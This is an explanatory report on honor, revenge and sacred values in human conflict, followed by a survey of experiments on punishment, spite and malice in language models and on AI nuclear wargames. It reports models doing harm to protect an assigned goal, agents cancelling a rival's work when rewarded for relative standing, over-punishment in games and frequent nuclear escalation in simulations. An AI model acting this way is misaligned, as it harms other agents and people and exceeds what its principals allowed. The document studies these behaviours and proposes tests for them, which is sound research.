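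The researchers combined ethnographic records, folklore, surveys from many countries and data on conflicts around the world. They found that the descendants of herders have more frequent and more severe conflicts today, and are more willing to take revenge and to punish others. A retitled version, *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor*, adds that their conflicts are more likely to be acts of retaliation. That result matters most for the argument, because poverty or a weak government could make any sort of conflict more common but would not so obviously increase the share fought over past wrongs.

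Herding ancestry is not randomly distributed, however. People tended to keep herds where the land was too dry for farming, and such places may differ from farming regions in wealth, government control and disputes over water. Any of these differences could cause conflict today even without a tradition of revenge. The folklore and survey evidence makes the cultural explanation more plausible but does not show how much of the extra conflict comes from culture.

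### Revenge for September 11 and the war in Iraq

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 let researchers measure the desire for revenge in individual voters. Iraq had not carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, but many Americans thought it had been involved. *Revenge in US Public Support for War Against Iraq* (Liberman and Skitka, 2017) combined two surveys of overlapping groups from the same online panel. One had measured people's desire for revenge, and the other had asked whether they believed Iraq was complicit in the attacks. Different researchers had designed the surveys without coordinating, so the questions about revenge could not prompt people's answers about Iraq.

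In *Vicarious Retribution in U.S. Public Support for War against Iraq* (2018), Liberman and Skitka linked a desire to avenge the September 11 attacks to support for the war. The link was strongest among people who saw Arabs and Muslims as all alike, and their anger also lasted longer. Anger increased support for the war partly by worsening feelings about Arabs and Muslims in general. Liberman and Skitka argue that this helps explain why hostility to Iraq rose sharply just after the attacks, before President Bush began accusing Iraq of ties to al-Qaeda.

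Correcting a mistaken belief about who is guilty may not satisfy someone who blames a whole group, because evidence that one member is innocent would not change the grievance against the group.

Other explanations account for much of the support for the Iraq War. *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, cites a Gallup poll of February 1998 in which seven in ten Americans said they would support an attack on Iraq. Revenge for September 11 cannot explain support that existed three years earlier, although it could explain why support rose again in 2001. Party loyalty also had a strong effect. The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, quotes Gary Jacobson's finding that Republicans who believed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had been involved in the attacks supported the war more than Democrats who believed both.

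The surveys also cannot show that vengefulness caused anyone to support invasion. Some people may favor harsh responses in general, which would lead them to report wanting both revenge and invasion. To test whether the desire for revenge itself increases support, an experiment would have to change that desire while leaving everything else the same.

### When an offer of money makes a settlement harder

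Experiments of this kind have studied a different obstacle to peace, sacred values, which people refuse to trade for material things. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, asked Palestinian and Israeli participants about compromises over issues that many of them regarded as sacred. Adding a material incentive to a proposed compromise increased violent opposition to it. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values.

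In the bargaining model, adding money to an offer can only make it more attractive. Suppose that a group would get 0.4 of the land on average by fighting, and its rival offers 0.35 plus money worth another 0.1. An ordinary group would accept, because 0.45 is better than 0.4. But if the group takes the offer as an insult, and its anger makes fighting worth 0.1 more to it, it will refuse, because fighting is now worth 0.5. It will also refuse 0.45 of the land without any money, which it would have accepted before the offer. If the rival would concede at most 0.6, another such insult would leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war. A symbolic concession that made fighting worth 0.05 less to the group would widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and the rival might not have to give up any land to make it.

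Fearon's side payments and Powell's coin toss both rely on the parties treating a disputed thing as something they can exchange. People who consider a city sacred might find gambling for it as offensive as selling it. Sacred values could therefore bring back the problem of indivisible prizes that Powell thought he had removed, even between parties that trust each other to honor the result.

The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran on how widely material offers backfire. His team worked with Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, and offered large sums of money and guarantees of a life free from political violence. The offers backfired on religious issues, such as the status of Jerusalem, and also on issues that began as secular, such as Iran's right to nuclear technology, so a value can become sacred during a dispute. Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred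 Values* describes random surveys of three publics in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which are better evidence than the usual samples of American student volunteers. Atran and Axelrod also interviewed leaders to see whether the leaders reacted as their people did.

The main weakness of these results is that they rest on what people said they were willing to do. Someone who expects a better offer has a reason to sound outraged, just as Fearon's states have a reason to exaggerate their resolve. But bluffing does not explain the pattern well. Someone who was only holding out for a better offer would have no reason to support violence more when the offer improved, or to soften in return for a gesture with no material value. Ginges and Atran conclude in a later review that people put principles ahead of expected outcomes when the two conflict. It remains uncertain how many of those who endorse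 violence in a survey would take part in it, or would keep refusing a real offer for years.

Offers can offend people even when no sacred value is at stake. Gottfried and Trager concluded from their survey about the Arctic that people's sense of fairness and the way leaders talk about a dispute may matter at least as much as material factors in explaining why some disputes end in war.

### Blattman's intangible incentives

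The economist Christopher Blattman groups revenge, glory and sacred principles together as "intangible incentives". In the interview by Matthews (2022), *An expert on why wars start*, he lists intangible incentives as one of five causes of war, along with unchecked leaders, misperceptions, uncertainty and commitment problems. Unchecked leaders are those who do not suffer the consequences of the wars they start. Uncertainty and commitment problems are Fearon's private information and unenforceable promises. Blattman calls only three of the five causes strategic.

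Blattman regards all five causes as exceptions to the norm. He thinks the costs of war pull rivals back toward peace, and that they fight only when something pulls them away from it. New York Journal of Books' *Why We Fight*, a review of his book, says he considers war more likely when several causes reinforce one another and an outside event such as an assassination intervenes. ProMarket's *An interview with Chris Blattman on Ukraine and why we fight* (2023) suggests that each cause can explain part of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

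Gang wars in Chicago show how the causes combine. In a summary of his book for the Next Big Idea Club, Blattman writes that the gang leaders he knows do not want to fight, because shooting drives away customers. Some fight anyway to avenge a brother or friend killed by a rival, accepting the losses. They also ignore most of the harm to their neighbors, who cannot hold them to account. This matches the earlier result that hostility too mild to close the bargaining range alone can still cause a war when something else has already narrowed it.

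Intangible incentives include more than preferences for conflict. Blattman's examples include Syrian rebels who fought for freedom from a dictator and peasants in El Salvador who fought because they resented how landlords treated them. The peasants may have wanted revenge. The rebels could have fought without wanting to harm anyone, because they valued freedom so much that the losses from war seemed small. In Fearon's model, this narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war but does not eliminate it, and a credible offer of freedom would end the war. Evidence that intangible incentives are common is therefore not evidence that many people value conflict itself.

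Honor, status and revenge are difficult to measure as motives for war. *Intangible Incentives*, an online text, uses a well-known attempt as its example, the economists Collier and Hoeffler's 2004 comparison of greed and grievance as causes of civil war. Greed is easier to study because researchers can count the money and resources that rebels might capture.

### Whether honor is just deterrence

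Much of this evidence has a simpler explanation, which is that leaders who fight for honor are protecting a reputation that will keep them safer later. A state that gives way in one dispute may invite demands in the next, so fighting over something trivial can be worthwhile. On this explanation, wars over honor result from private information, since a leader fights because rivals cannot see his resolve and have to judge it from what he does.

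Governments do consider their reputations when deciding whether to fight. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. Challengers also consider their opponents' reputations. Before Argentina went to war with Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister could look back on a series of British retreats, which the same article traces to the Suez Crisis of 1956. A leader who worries about looking weak is not necessarily irrational or fond of fighting.

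The results for Southern presidents fit this explanation well, and Dafoe and Caughey describe the motive as concern for reputation. But a president can want a reputation for resolve because it is useful, or because his upbringing taught him that backing down is shameful. Both motives would lead to the same behavior in most disputes.

Valuing honor for itself and valuing a reputation for its usefulness lead to different choices when the reputation has no further use. Suppose that standing firm leaves a state 0.1 worse off than giving way, and that a reputation for firmness is worth 0.04 in each later dispute. A leader who wants the reputation only for its usefulness will stand firm if he expects at least three more disputes. A leader who values honor itself at more than 0.1 will stand firm even if he expects none. To tell the two motives apart, researchers could test whether Southern presidents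 differ less from other presidents when future challenges are unlikely. The test would be imperfect, because other countries are always watching and a president may care about the reputation his successors inherit.

Secret concessions offer a second test. In 1962 Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey to help settle the Cuban missile crisis, on condition that the Soviet Union keep the agreement secret. Secrecy protects a leader's reputation, so a leader who cares only about deterrence should be willing to concede in secret, while one who finds the concession itself shameful would still refuse. If archives showed that Southern presidents made as many secret concessions as others but fewer public ones, that would favor the deterrence explanation.

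Researchers could also compare leaders who have other ways to prove their resolve, such as moving troops to a border, with leaders who have none. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo warn that the effects of reputation are hard to observe during a crisis, because challengers have already raised or lowered their demands in response to it. A state with a fearsome reputation may face few challenges, and those it does face may come from unusually determined opponents. Dafoe and Caughey built a formal model partly to deal with this selection effect.

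Some of the evidence is hard to explain as deterrence. The German plan for a last battle offered no prospect of victory, and Atran's participants became more hostile when the offer included safety from political violence, which is what deterrence is meant to provide. Americans who wanted to avenge September 11 by attacking Iraq may have hoped to frighten other enemies, but that would not explain why the desire for revenge had the strongest effect among people who saw all Arabs and Muslims as alike. This evidence comes mostly from surveys and single historical cases, and the comparison of presidents is also compatible with deterrence.

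Most likely, both are at work and a useful habit has turned into a value. Revenge may once have protected herds from thieves, and the descendants of herders kept valuing it after many of them gave up herding. People in the laboratory likewise punished someone who would never learn of it.

Mutual transparency could stop fights between agents that only want to prove their resolve, but an agent that finds conceding shameful would still refuse.

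### What carries over to AI systems

Lebow's percentages do not apply to AI systems, because his explanation of standing depends on human psychology. He argues that people need self-esteem and project this need onto their countries, so they feel better about themselves when their country wins. Nobody has shown that an AI system has self-esteem to protect, and no AI system grew up in a family that taught it to answer insults. AI systems also lack the bodily anger that Frank thought made human threats credible.

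The conditions that may have produced honor cultures could arise more easily among AI systems. Herders owned things that were easy to steal and had no court to protect them. An AI agent that trades online might hold money or data that another agent could take in seconds, with no authority able to return it. If developers kept the agents that lost least to theft, they might get agents that retaliate, without intending to teach revenge. Whether these agents would value retaliation itself is uncertain, for the same reason that it is uncertain whether presidents do.

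Language models could also pick up such values directly from their training text. Cao and colleagues used folklore as evidence of how much a culture emphasizes revenge, and the training text presumably includes similar stories. A model may be able to describe a feud convincingly without wanting one. But developers could test the influence of text by training many copies of a system on different material and placing them in the same disputes. Historians cannot run this experiment, and their sample of Southern presidents is limited to 11.

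Lebow also thinks that the link between war and standing has weakened. By his figures, the great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and 29% of the time between 1815 and 1914. He argues that starting a war now often lowers a state's prestige, and that countries such as Canada and Japan have found other ways to gain it. How much people value winning can thus depend on what others admire. The equivalent for AI systems would be what their training rewards, which developers can change much faster than a society changes what it admires.

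Human motives would matter most directly in a conflict between people and AI systems. If one AI system caused a disaster, people who saw all AI systems as alike might want to punish harmless ones, as some Americans wanted to punish Iraq after the September 11 attacks. An AI system that was trying to make peace but understood only material interests might offer people a generous payment for something they held sacred, such as their right to govern themselves, and make them more willing to fight.

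## Experiments on punishment and malice in language models

When researchers ask a language model how it feels about an unfair act, its answer predicts whether it will punish the offender.

### Paying to punish a stranger

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which an observer can punish unfairness between two strangers. The strangers earn 30 points together, and one of them, the divider, splits the points anywhere from 15 each to 20 to 10 in the divider's favor. The observer has 10 points and can give up a set number of them, which varies from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The victim gets nothing back, and because each of the 60 rounds involves new strangers, punishing brings the observer no later benefit. Before and after deciding, the observer rates how pleasant and how intense its feelings are.

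Liu and colleagues ran the game with 1,159 Chinese-speaking adults and four models: GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each of 1,017 real participants, they gave every model that person's age, gender and personality scores, which produced 4,068 model agents. People and models made 796,100 decisions in all. The study is less broad than it looks from these numbers, since all the agents ran on just four models.

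All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models accepted equal splits but punished a split of 16 to 14 almost as readily as one of 20 to 10, and the price affected them less. A divider who kept 16 of the 30 points usually lost all 16.

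An observer that gives up 9 points to destroy 16 values each point of damage at 0.56 of its own points or more. That is more than enough to make a threat of retaliation credible. But the experiment only offered punishments that destroyed more points than the observer gave up, so, like most experiments with people, it can't show whether a model is vengeful enough to rule out every settlement.

The models behaved as if they were following a rule that unfairness deserves punishment, which fits the definition of a punitive preference. They were not spiteful, because they mostly left fair dividers alone. A dislike of inequality does not explain their choices well either. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models prefer equal splits in games where one player divides the money, and seem to dislike inequality more than people typically do. But punishing a split of 16 to 14 leaves the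 divider with 0 and the victim with 14, which is much less equal.

The worse a model said it felt about a split, the more likely it was to punish. After adjusting for the price of punishing, the correlation between how pleasant the reported feelings were and whether the model punished was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. All the models except GPT-3.5 also reported feeling better after punishing than after accepting the split.

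Two of the models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They behaved more like people than the other two did because the price of punishing affected their decisions more. But their reported feelings also influenced their decisions more. When punishing was expensive, feelings had less effect on people's decisions but more effect on those of the reasoning models. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more, so it may not have understood the price.

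To test whether the feelings caused the punishment, Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking about emotions. People and models both punished less. A separate group of people solved a math problem on the same kind of answer grid, and they also punished less than people who rated their feelings, so marking a grid didn't explain the harsher punishment. The researchers didn't report this comparison for the models. A question about feelings might prompt a model to write like an indignant bystander, a character that is probably common in its training text. Whatever the mechanism, operators who ask an AI system how it feels about a rival's conduct may make it more willing to punish.

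*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) also found models harsher than people. It compared how models and people think observers respond when someone breaks a social norm. The models described observers who condemn and intervene, but left out the shame and guilt that people feel when a relative misbehaves, and their doubt about whether it is their place to step in.

### Punishment without grudges

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four model agents play the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with people. The models were six versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Teo's main finding was that each model settles on one depth of strategic reasoning and keeps it from round to round instead of learning from what the others do. In one version of the game, players could pay 1 token after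 each round to anonymously remove 3 tokens from another player.

Three of the six models punished generous players more than stingy ones. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the punishment a player received rose by 0.62 for each extra token the player had contributed. The largest model instead punished low contributors more. Allowing punishment lowered contributions in the final round by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens, whereas in the human experiments it raised them by about 12.

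Some people who punish generous players are probably getting back at those who punished them earlier. Teo tested whether language models do the same by comparing the punishment a player received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and +0.12 for every model, which suggests that the models were not retaliating. Two of the three models that punished generous players did so in the first round, before anyone had punished them.

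Teo's test for retaliation is weaker than these numbers make it seem. The punishment prompt printed in his paper lists what each player contributed in the current round but doesn't mention past punishment. If the models saw nothing else, they had no way to retaliate. Teo also recorded zero punishment whenever his software could not read a model's answer. He thinks this has little effect on the correlation, but such zeros tend to pull a correlation toward zero. He warns that which players the models punished varied with model size and prompt wording.

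Both sets of results make sense if models punish wrongs described in the current prompt but carry no resentment from one decision to the next. Liu and colleagues' prompts described the offense and asked the models about their feelings, while Teo's models would have had to react to an event from the previous round. Size may also matter, since Teo's largest model punished the players whom most people would blame, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are about twenty times larger.

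A deployed AI agent might retaliate where Teo's models did not, because it may keep a written record of its dealings with a rival and reread it before each decision. Researchers could test this by telling a model who had punished it and how much, then letting it respond.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a larger comparison, also found frequent punishment that did little good. The median model bought punishment in 97% of its runs. Among the eleven models with complete data, those that spent most on punishment saw their contributions fall furthest, while the two that never punished did not change their contributions. Eleven models are too few to show that punishment caused the fall. Still, developers who want AI systems to deter attacks by punishing attackers should not assume that current models will punish the right party,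 or that punishment will have the effect it has on people.

### Harm as a means to a goal

Models may also do harm to complete a task, without wanting the harm itself. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) first asked one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be worse to do. They then paired 14 goals with 18 harms and told the model that it could save its goal only by doing the harm. Rankings based on the model's first answers explained over half of the variation in its decisions about pairs that the researchers had not used for fitting.

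The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was important and less willing when the harm was severe. An agent with a taste for inflicting harm would be more willing when the harm was severe. This model treated harm as an undesirable means of keeping its goal. The experiment could not show how the model would behave with no goal at stake, because the harm served a purpose in every case.

The rate of harmful behavior depended heavily on how the researchers presented the choice. The model chose the harmful action 48% of the time when it described its next step in a sentence and 74% of the time when it had to call a software tool. In a simulated mailbox, it did harm in 45% of runs if the prompt stated that harm was the only way to save the goal, 25% if the model had to work this out, and 3% if it also had to find the relevant messages. But in 84% of the runs in this last version, it neither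 did the harm nor refused, so a low rate of harmful behavior can mean that a model failed to notice its opportunity.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested models in direct competition. Two copies of a model each had to finish a software release on shared computers, and each could cancel the other's work, although its instructions made it responsible only for its own. In some runs, Kanchi scored each agent on its own result. In others, the score depended only on the difference between the two results, which amounts to giving the agent a spite weight of 1.

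No model interfered with its rival unless the prompt listed that option. Kanchi tested three models with the option listed, running each 52 times per condition. None interfered when she scored them on their own results and didn't state how interfering would affect their score. When she scored them on the difference between their results and their rival's and stated the effect, GLM-5 interfered in 18 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs, mostly citing the harm to the other agent.

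These models mostly did what their scoring rewarded. They came closest to spite in nine runs where Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek V3.2 interfered with a rival even though its own score did not depend on the rival's. But canceling the rival's jobs would presumably have freed some of the shared computers, so the agents may have been acting in their own interest.

### Asking a model about its motives

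A model's explanation of why it punished someone may be unreliable, because models describe motives in a slanted way. In Wu and Shi (2026), *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, models judged the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague for fraud. Compared with human participants, the models gave him more credit for good motives and were less inclined to think he wanted to harm his colleague.

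Wu and Shi tested whether the models' ratings concealed a darker opinion. In one model, Gemma 4 12B, they trained linear probes, which are simple detectors for a concept in a model's internal activity, and compared the probes' scores with the model's own ratings. On their scale, 0 matched texts that described the opposite motive and 1 matched texts that stated the motive outright. When the doctor reported the fraud to the authorities, his intent to harm scored 0.16 on the probe and 0.01 in the model's rating, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model therefore didn't appear to conceal a judgment of malice. It did overstate duty, which scored 0.66 on the probe and 1.26 in the model's rating.

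The model did attribute malice to a character when the story gave a reason for it. In a similar story about an insurance employee, it almost never wrote unprompted that he wanted to hurt his colleagues, while 8.5% to 16.3% of people did. When the researchers added a sentence giving him a grudge, the model named such a motive in 55% to 93% of its answers.

Wu and Shi studied models' judgments about a person, not about the models themselves. If models describe themselves in the same way, a model that says it punished someone out of duty may be overstating its sense of duty, and its failure to mention malice would be little evidence of whether malice was involved.

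Models' stated preferences are also a poor guide to how hard they will work for something. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and were told that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Telling a model to make an effort raised the figure to 77%.

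A model that says it would like a rival to suffer may therefore do nothing to bring it about. But when Jaipersaud and Creager inserted an answer choosing the harmful option, their model took the harmful action about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% after an inserted refusal. The two findings are compatible because carrying out a choice just made is different from working harder for a reward. A model's answers about harm are probably most informative just before it decides whether to do that harm.

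### What a test of spite needs

Few researchers have looked for spite in language models directly. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tests for envy-like preferences, and its review found no earlier test that was defined in line with the psychological meaning of envy. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) sorts models' reasoning into prosocial and individualistic kinds. It leaves out the competitive kind because its agents are not told to compare their results with others', so this classification would not identify rivalry even if it were present.

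An experiment can only show spite if the agent has to give something up to cause harm. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some of the eight models withheld information that other agents needed, although they were instructed to maximize the group's revenue. The models neither gained nor gave up anything by withholding it, so they may have been careless rather than hostile. Giving up points in an economic game is not much better evidence of spite, because a model has no use for them. A more realistic experiment would require the model to give up something it needs for its task.

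In *HarvestBench* (2026), agents have to use fuel to avoid killing animals. An agent that kills an animal to save fuel is indifferent to harm. If agents instead had to use fuel to reach and kill an animal, any killing would be evidence of something worse than indifference.

The harm must also bring no later benefit, such as deterring someone, freeing up shared computers or protecting a goal. Niszczota and Grützner's experiment with people is a good template, because they told participants that nobody would gain when a participant spent a token to destroy five of someone else's. The instructions must not reward the harm either, so the agent can't be scored on its lead over others or asked to play a ruthless competitor.

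A test for malice also needs a victim who has done nothing wrong, because otherwise it may detect a punitive preference instead. Researchers also need to check that the model understands the payoffs. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the size of the payoffs in one Vietnamese version of the prisoner's dilemma, and maximized penalties that it was supposed to minimize. Someone looking only at its choices might have taken the mistake for malice.

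| Experiment | Harm costs the agent something | No later benefit | No instruction rewards harm | Victim did nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Only points | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teo | Only tokens | No, the same group plays ten rounds | Yes | Sometimes |
| Jaipersaud and Creager | No, refusing costs the goal | No | No, harm serves the assigned goal | Varies |
| Kanchi, scored on the difference | Not measured | No | No | Yes |
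| Kanchi, scored on own result | Not measured | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No experiment in the table meets every condition. Researchers could adapt an existing one from *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, in which Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for the opposite of spite. A model has filled the queue for a shared server with its own jobs when a second agent arrives and cannot start. The researchers record whether the model gives up any places. All five models they tested sometimes behaved as though they cared about other agents, though how often varied greatly with the setting. Claude Opus 4.8 also helped more when it had to give up less, so the size of the sacrifice does seem to affect a model's choices.

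A spite test could let the model give up some of its own server time to delete finished work belonging to an agent with an unrelated task on another server. If it gave up one hour to delete three hours of work, its spite weight would be at least a third. If it gave up one hour to delete one, its weight would be at least 1, and two such agents would have no settlement that both preferred to war. The prompt would have to list the deletion as an option, because Kanchi's models interfered only when the prompt listed the option to do so. The researchers could also let the model delete an unused file for the same amount of server time, to check that it wasn't simply using whatever option it saw.

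Psychologists have a questionnaire that would work as a quick first screening for spite in language models. The questionnaire, used in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), asks a person to make six choices about dividing points with someone else. A formula converts the average amounts into an angle, and anyone below about −12 degrees counts as competitive. Someone who kept 85 points on average and gave the other person 40 would score about −16 degrees, while someone who kept 85 and gave 45 would score about −8 and count as individualistic. Since Zhou and Ackerman found that stated preferences did not motivate models, researchers would have to follow up a competitive score with a test in which the model could do real damage.

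Even a good test can miss rare spite. A model that does no harm in 52 runs could still have a true rate of harm as high as about 6%, and a company might run it millions of times. Cassel and colleagues also warn that behavior alone does not reveal a motive, since a model that shares its resources may be doing so to serve some larger goal. A model that gave something up to delete a stranger's work might likewise have a reason the researchers had not thought of, so they would need to repeat the test in different settings before calling the model spiteful.

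## Language models in simulated wars

A model that punishes a stranger over a few points in a game might behave differently in charge of an army, so researchers study this with wargames in which language models play governments in a crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. The models raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and none offered a concession, even when losing.

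Earlier wargames were simpler. In Rivera and colleagues (2024), eight agents each played a country and chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and as far as nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and Payne notes that the models were much more aggressive than the experts. Before these language-model studies, a 2021 study had found that heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use, according to Stanford HAI. Since 2024, researchers have tested more capable models and added long games with memory and bluffing, real countries, and repeated runs of the same question.

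### How Payne's game worked

Payne loosely based his two invented states on the Cold War superpowers. State Alpha had the better nuclear forces and State Beta had the larger army. Every turn, each model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both models acted at the same time.

The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs. Payne numbered them from −95 to 1000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The eight rungs below zero are concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender. At zero, a state returns its forces to where they were before the crisis. The rungs from there to 100 are diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, and at 125 a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. A limited nuclear strike on a military target is at 450, a threat to destroy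 major cities at 850, and a nuclear attack on the capital and population centers at 1000.

In each turn of Payne's games, the side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the rungs, and a lead of 5 won the game. He ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

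He used seven scenarios: a test of a state's alliances, a race for rare minerals, two crises in which one power was overtaking the other, a feared nuclear first strike, a plot to overthrow the government, and a military standoff over a strategic territory.

### How often the models went nuclear

The table shows how high each model climbed, as a share of the 14 games it played (a game against itself counts twice).

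| Model | 125 or above | 450 or above | 850 or above | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of games, at least one model reached rung 450 or above, which Payne counts as using nuclear weapons. That figure may be slightly too high, because rungs 850 and 950 are threats, and by Payne's account models made such threats three times without anyone having used a nuclear weapon.

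The rate is much lower when counted by decision instead of by game. Payne's appendix lists 28 choices at 450 or above that left the rival at least one more turn to respond, out of about 650 choices in all. Even if both models had also chosen 450 or above on the last turn of every game, the total would be about 11% of choices.

Accidents also caused escalation. When a model chose a nuclear rung, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would move it up one to three rungs, and only that model would know this was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached 1000 twice, but only because accidents raised its choices of 950 and 725. Only Gemini chose 1000. The title of an online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, makes this point. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate.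 Two states could therefore enter the kind of feud that false alarms cause between vengeful agents, even if neither is vengeful.

### Why no model conceded

In the King's College London paper *Shall we play a game*, Payne writes that losing models "escalated or died trying". He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they see any concession as ruining their reputation.

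The rules are a simpler explanation. A model that chose a concession instead of zero would only widen the gap between its rung and its rival's and lose more territory. It could not offer a compromise to end the crisis, because the game continued unless a side surrendered. Unless both sides launched everything at once, one side's gain was the other's loss, so there was no bargaining range. Any player trying to win would refuse to concede, whether or not it valued victory for its own sake.

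Payne's scenarios also discouraged concessions. In the scenario that tested alliances, he told the models that "backing down will be interpreted as strategic weakness". The models saw the results of every earlier turn, so they could have worked out that the more forceful side gained ground, even though they did not see the scoring numbers.

The models also gave up more than their lack of formal concessions suggests, because a model that stays on low rungs while its rival climbs loses territory. GPT-5.2 did this in the games without deadlines and lost all four it played against other models. In its game against itself, one side slowly lost ground for 40 turns, and neither side went above 125. A model that valued victory highly would probably have escalated in these games, so that explanation fits GPT-5.2 poorly.

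### Deadlines and reputation

GPT-5.2 escalated to 450 or above in all eight of its games with a deadline, compared with one in six without one. It won six of the eight. In the race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

Building a reputation cannot explain that choice, since no turns were left in which a reputation could be useful. The goal in the prompt explains the choice well, because Payne had told both models that whoever held more territory at the deadline would get everything.

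The deadline may not have been the only cause. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming prompts, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effects. In the first-strike scenario, where Gemini deliberately chose 1000, he told the models that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In the scenario about a plot to overthrow the government, he told them that "all options must be considered". A model that followed these instructions would escalate even if it disliked war.

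Claude talked more about reputation. Playing against itself, one copy justified a large nuclear escalation by warning that "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". The game had no other rivals, but Payne's scenario described other powers watching the dispute. Claude's concern for its reputation might be its own, or Claude might have been going along with the scenario.

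Gemini's explanations also closely match the character it was playing. Payne had described the leader of State Beta as prone to dramatic gestures but ultimately calculating, and in that role Gemini wrote, "I know when I am performing for the cameras".

In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents concluded that escalating was safe and attacked. Knowing a rival's intentions better did not bring peace, because the game offered no settlement that both sides could prefer to fighting.

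### Concern for what the war destroys

Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The score therefore gave models little reason to spare cities. Even so, Claude never went to 1000, though it went to 850 in about two thirds of its games. GPT-5.2 described one set of nuclear strikes as "explicitly avoiding population centers", but the accident rule then turned them into an attack on cities.

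These limits are evidence against a taste for inflicting harm, since the highest rung would have done the most damage. They also suggest that the two models gave some weight to avoiding destruction, but too little to rule out smaller nuclear strikes when those strikes raised their score. Gemini showed less restraint and threatened to launch at population centers in the race for minerals.

### Advising a government without a score to win

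*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with no opponent to beat and no goal of winning. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI asked the models to advise a real country on a single decision. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation and 25 each concern arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and adding sentences about the threat. They gave each prompt to each model five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

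In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The table leaves out the two conventional options.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% |
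| Qwen3 | 45% | 15% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% |
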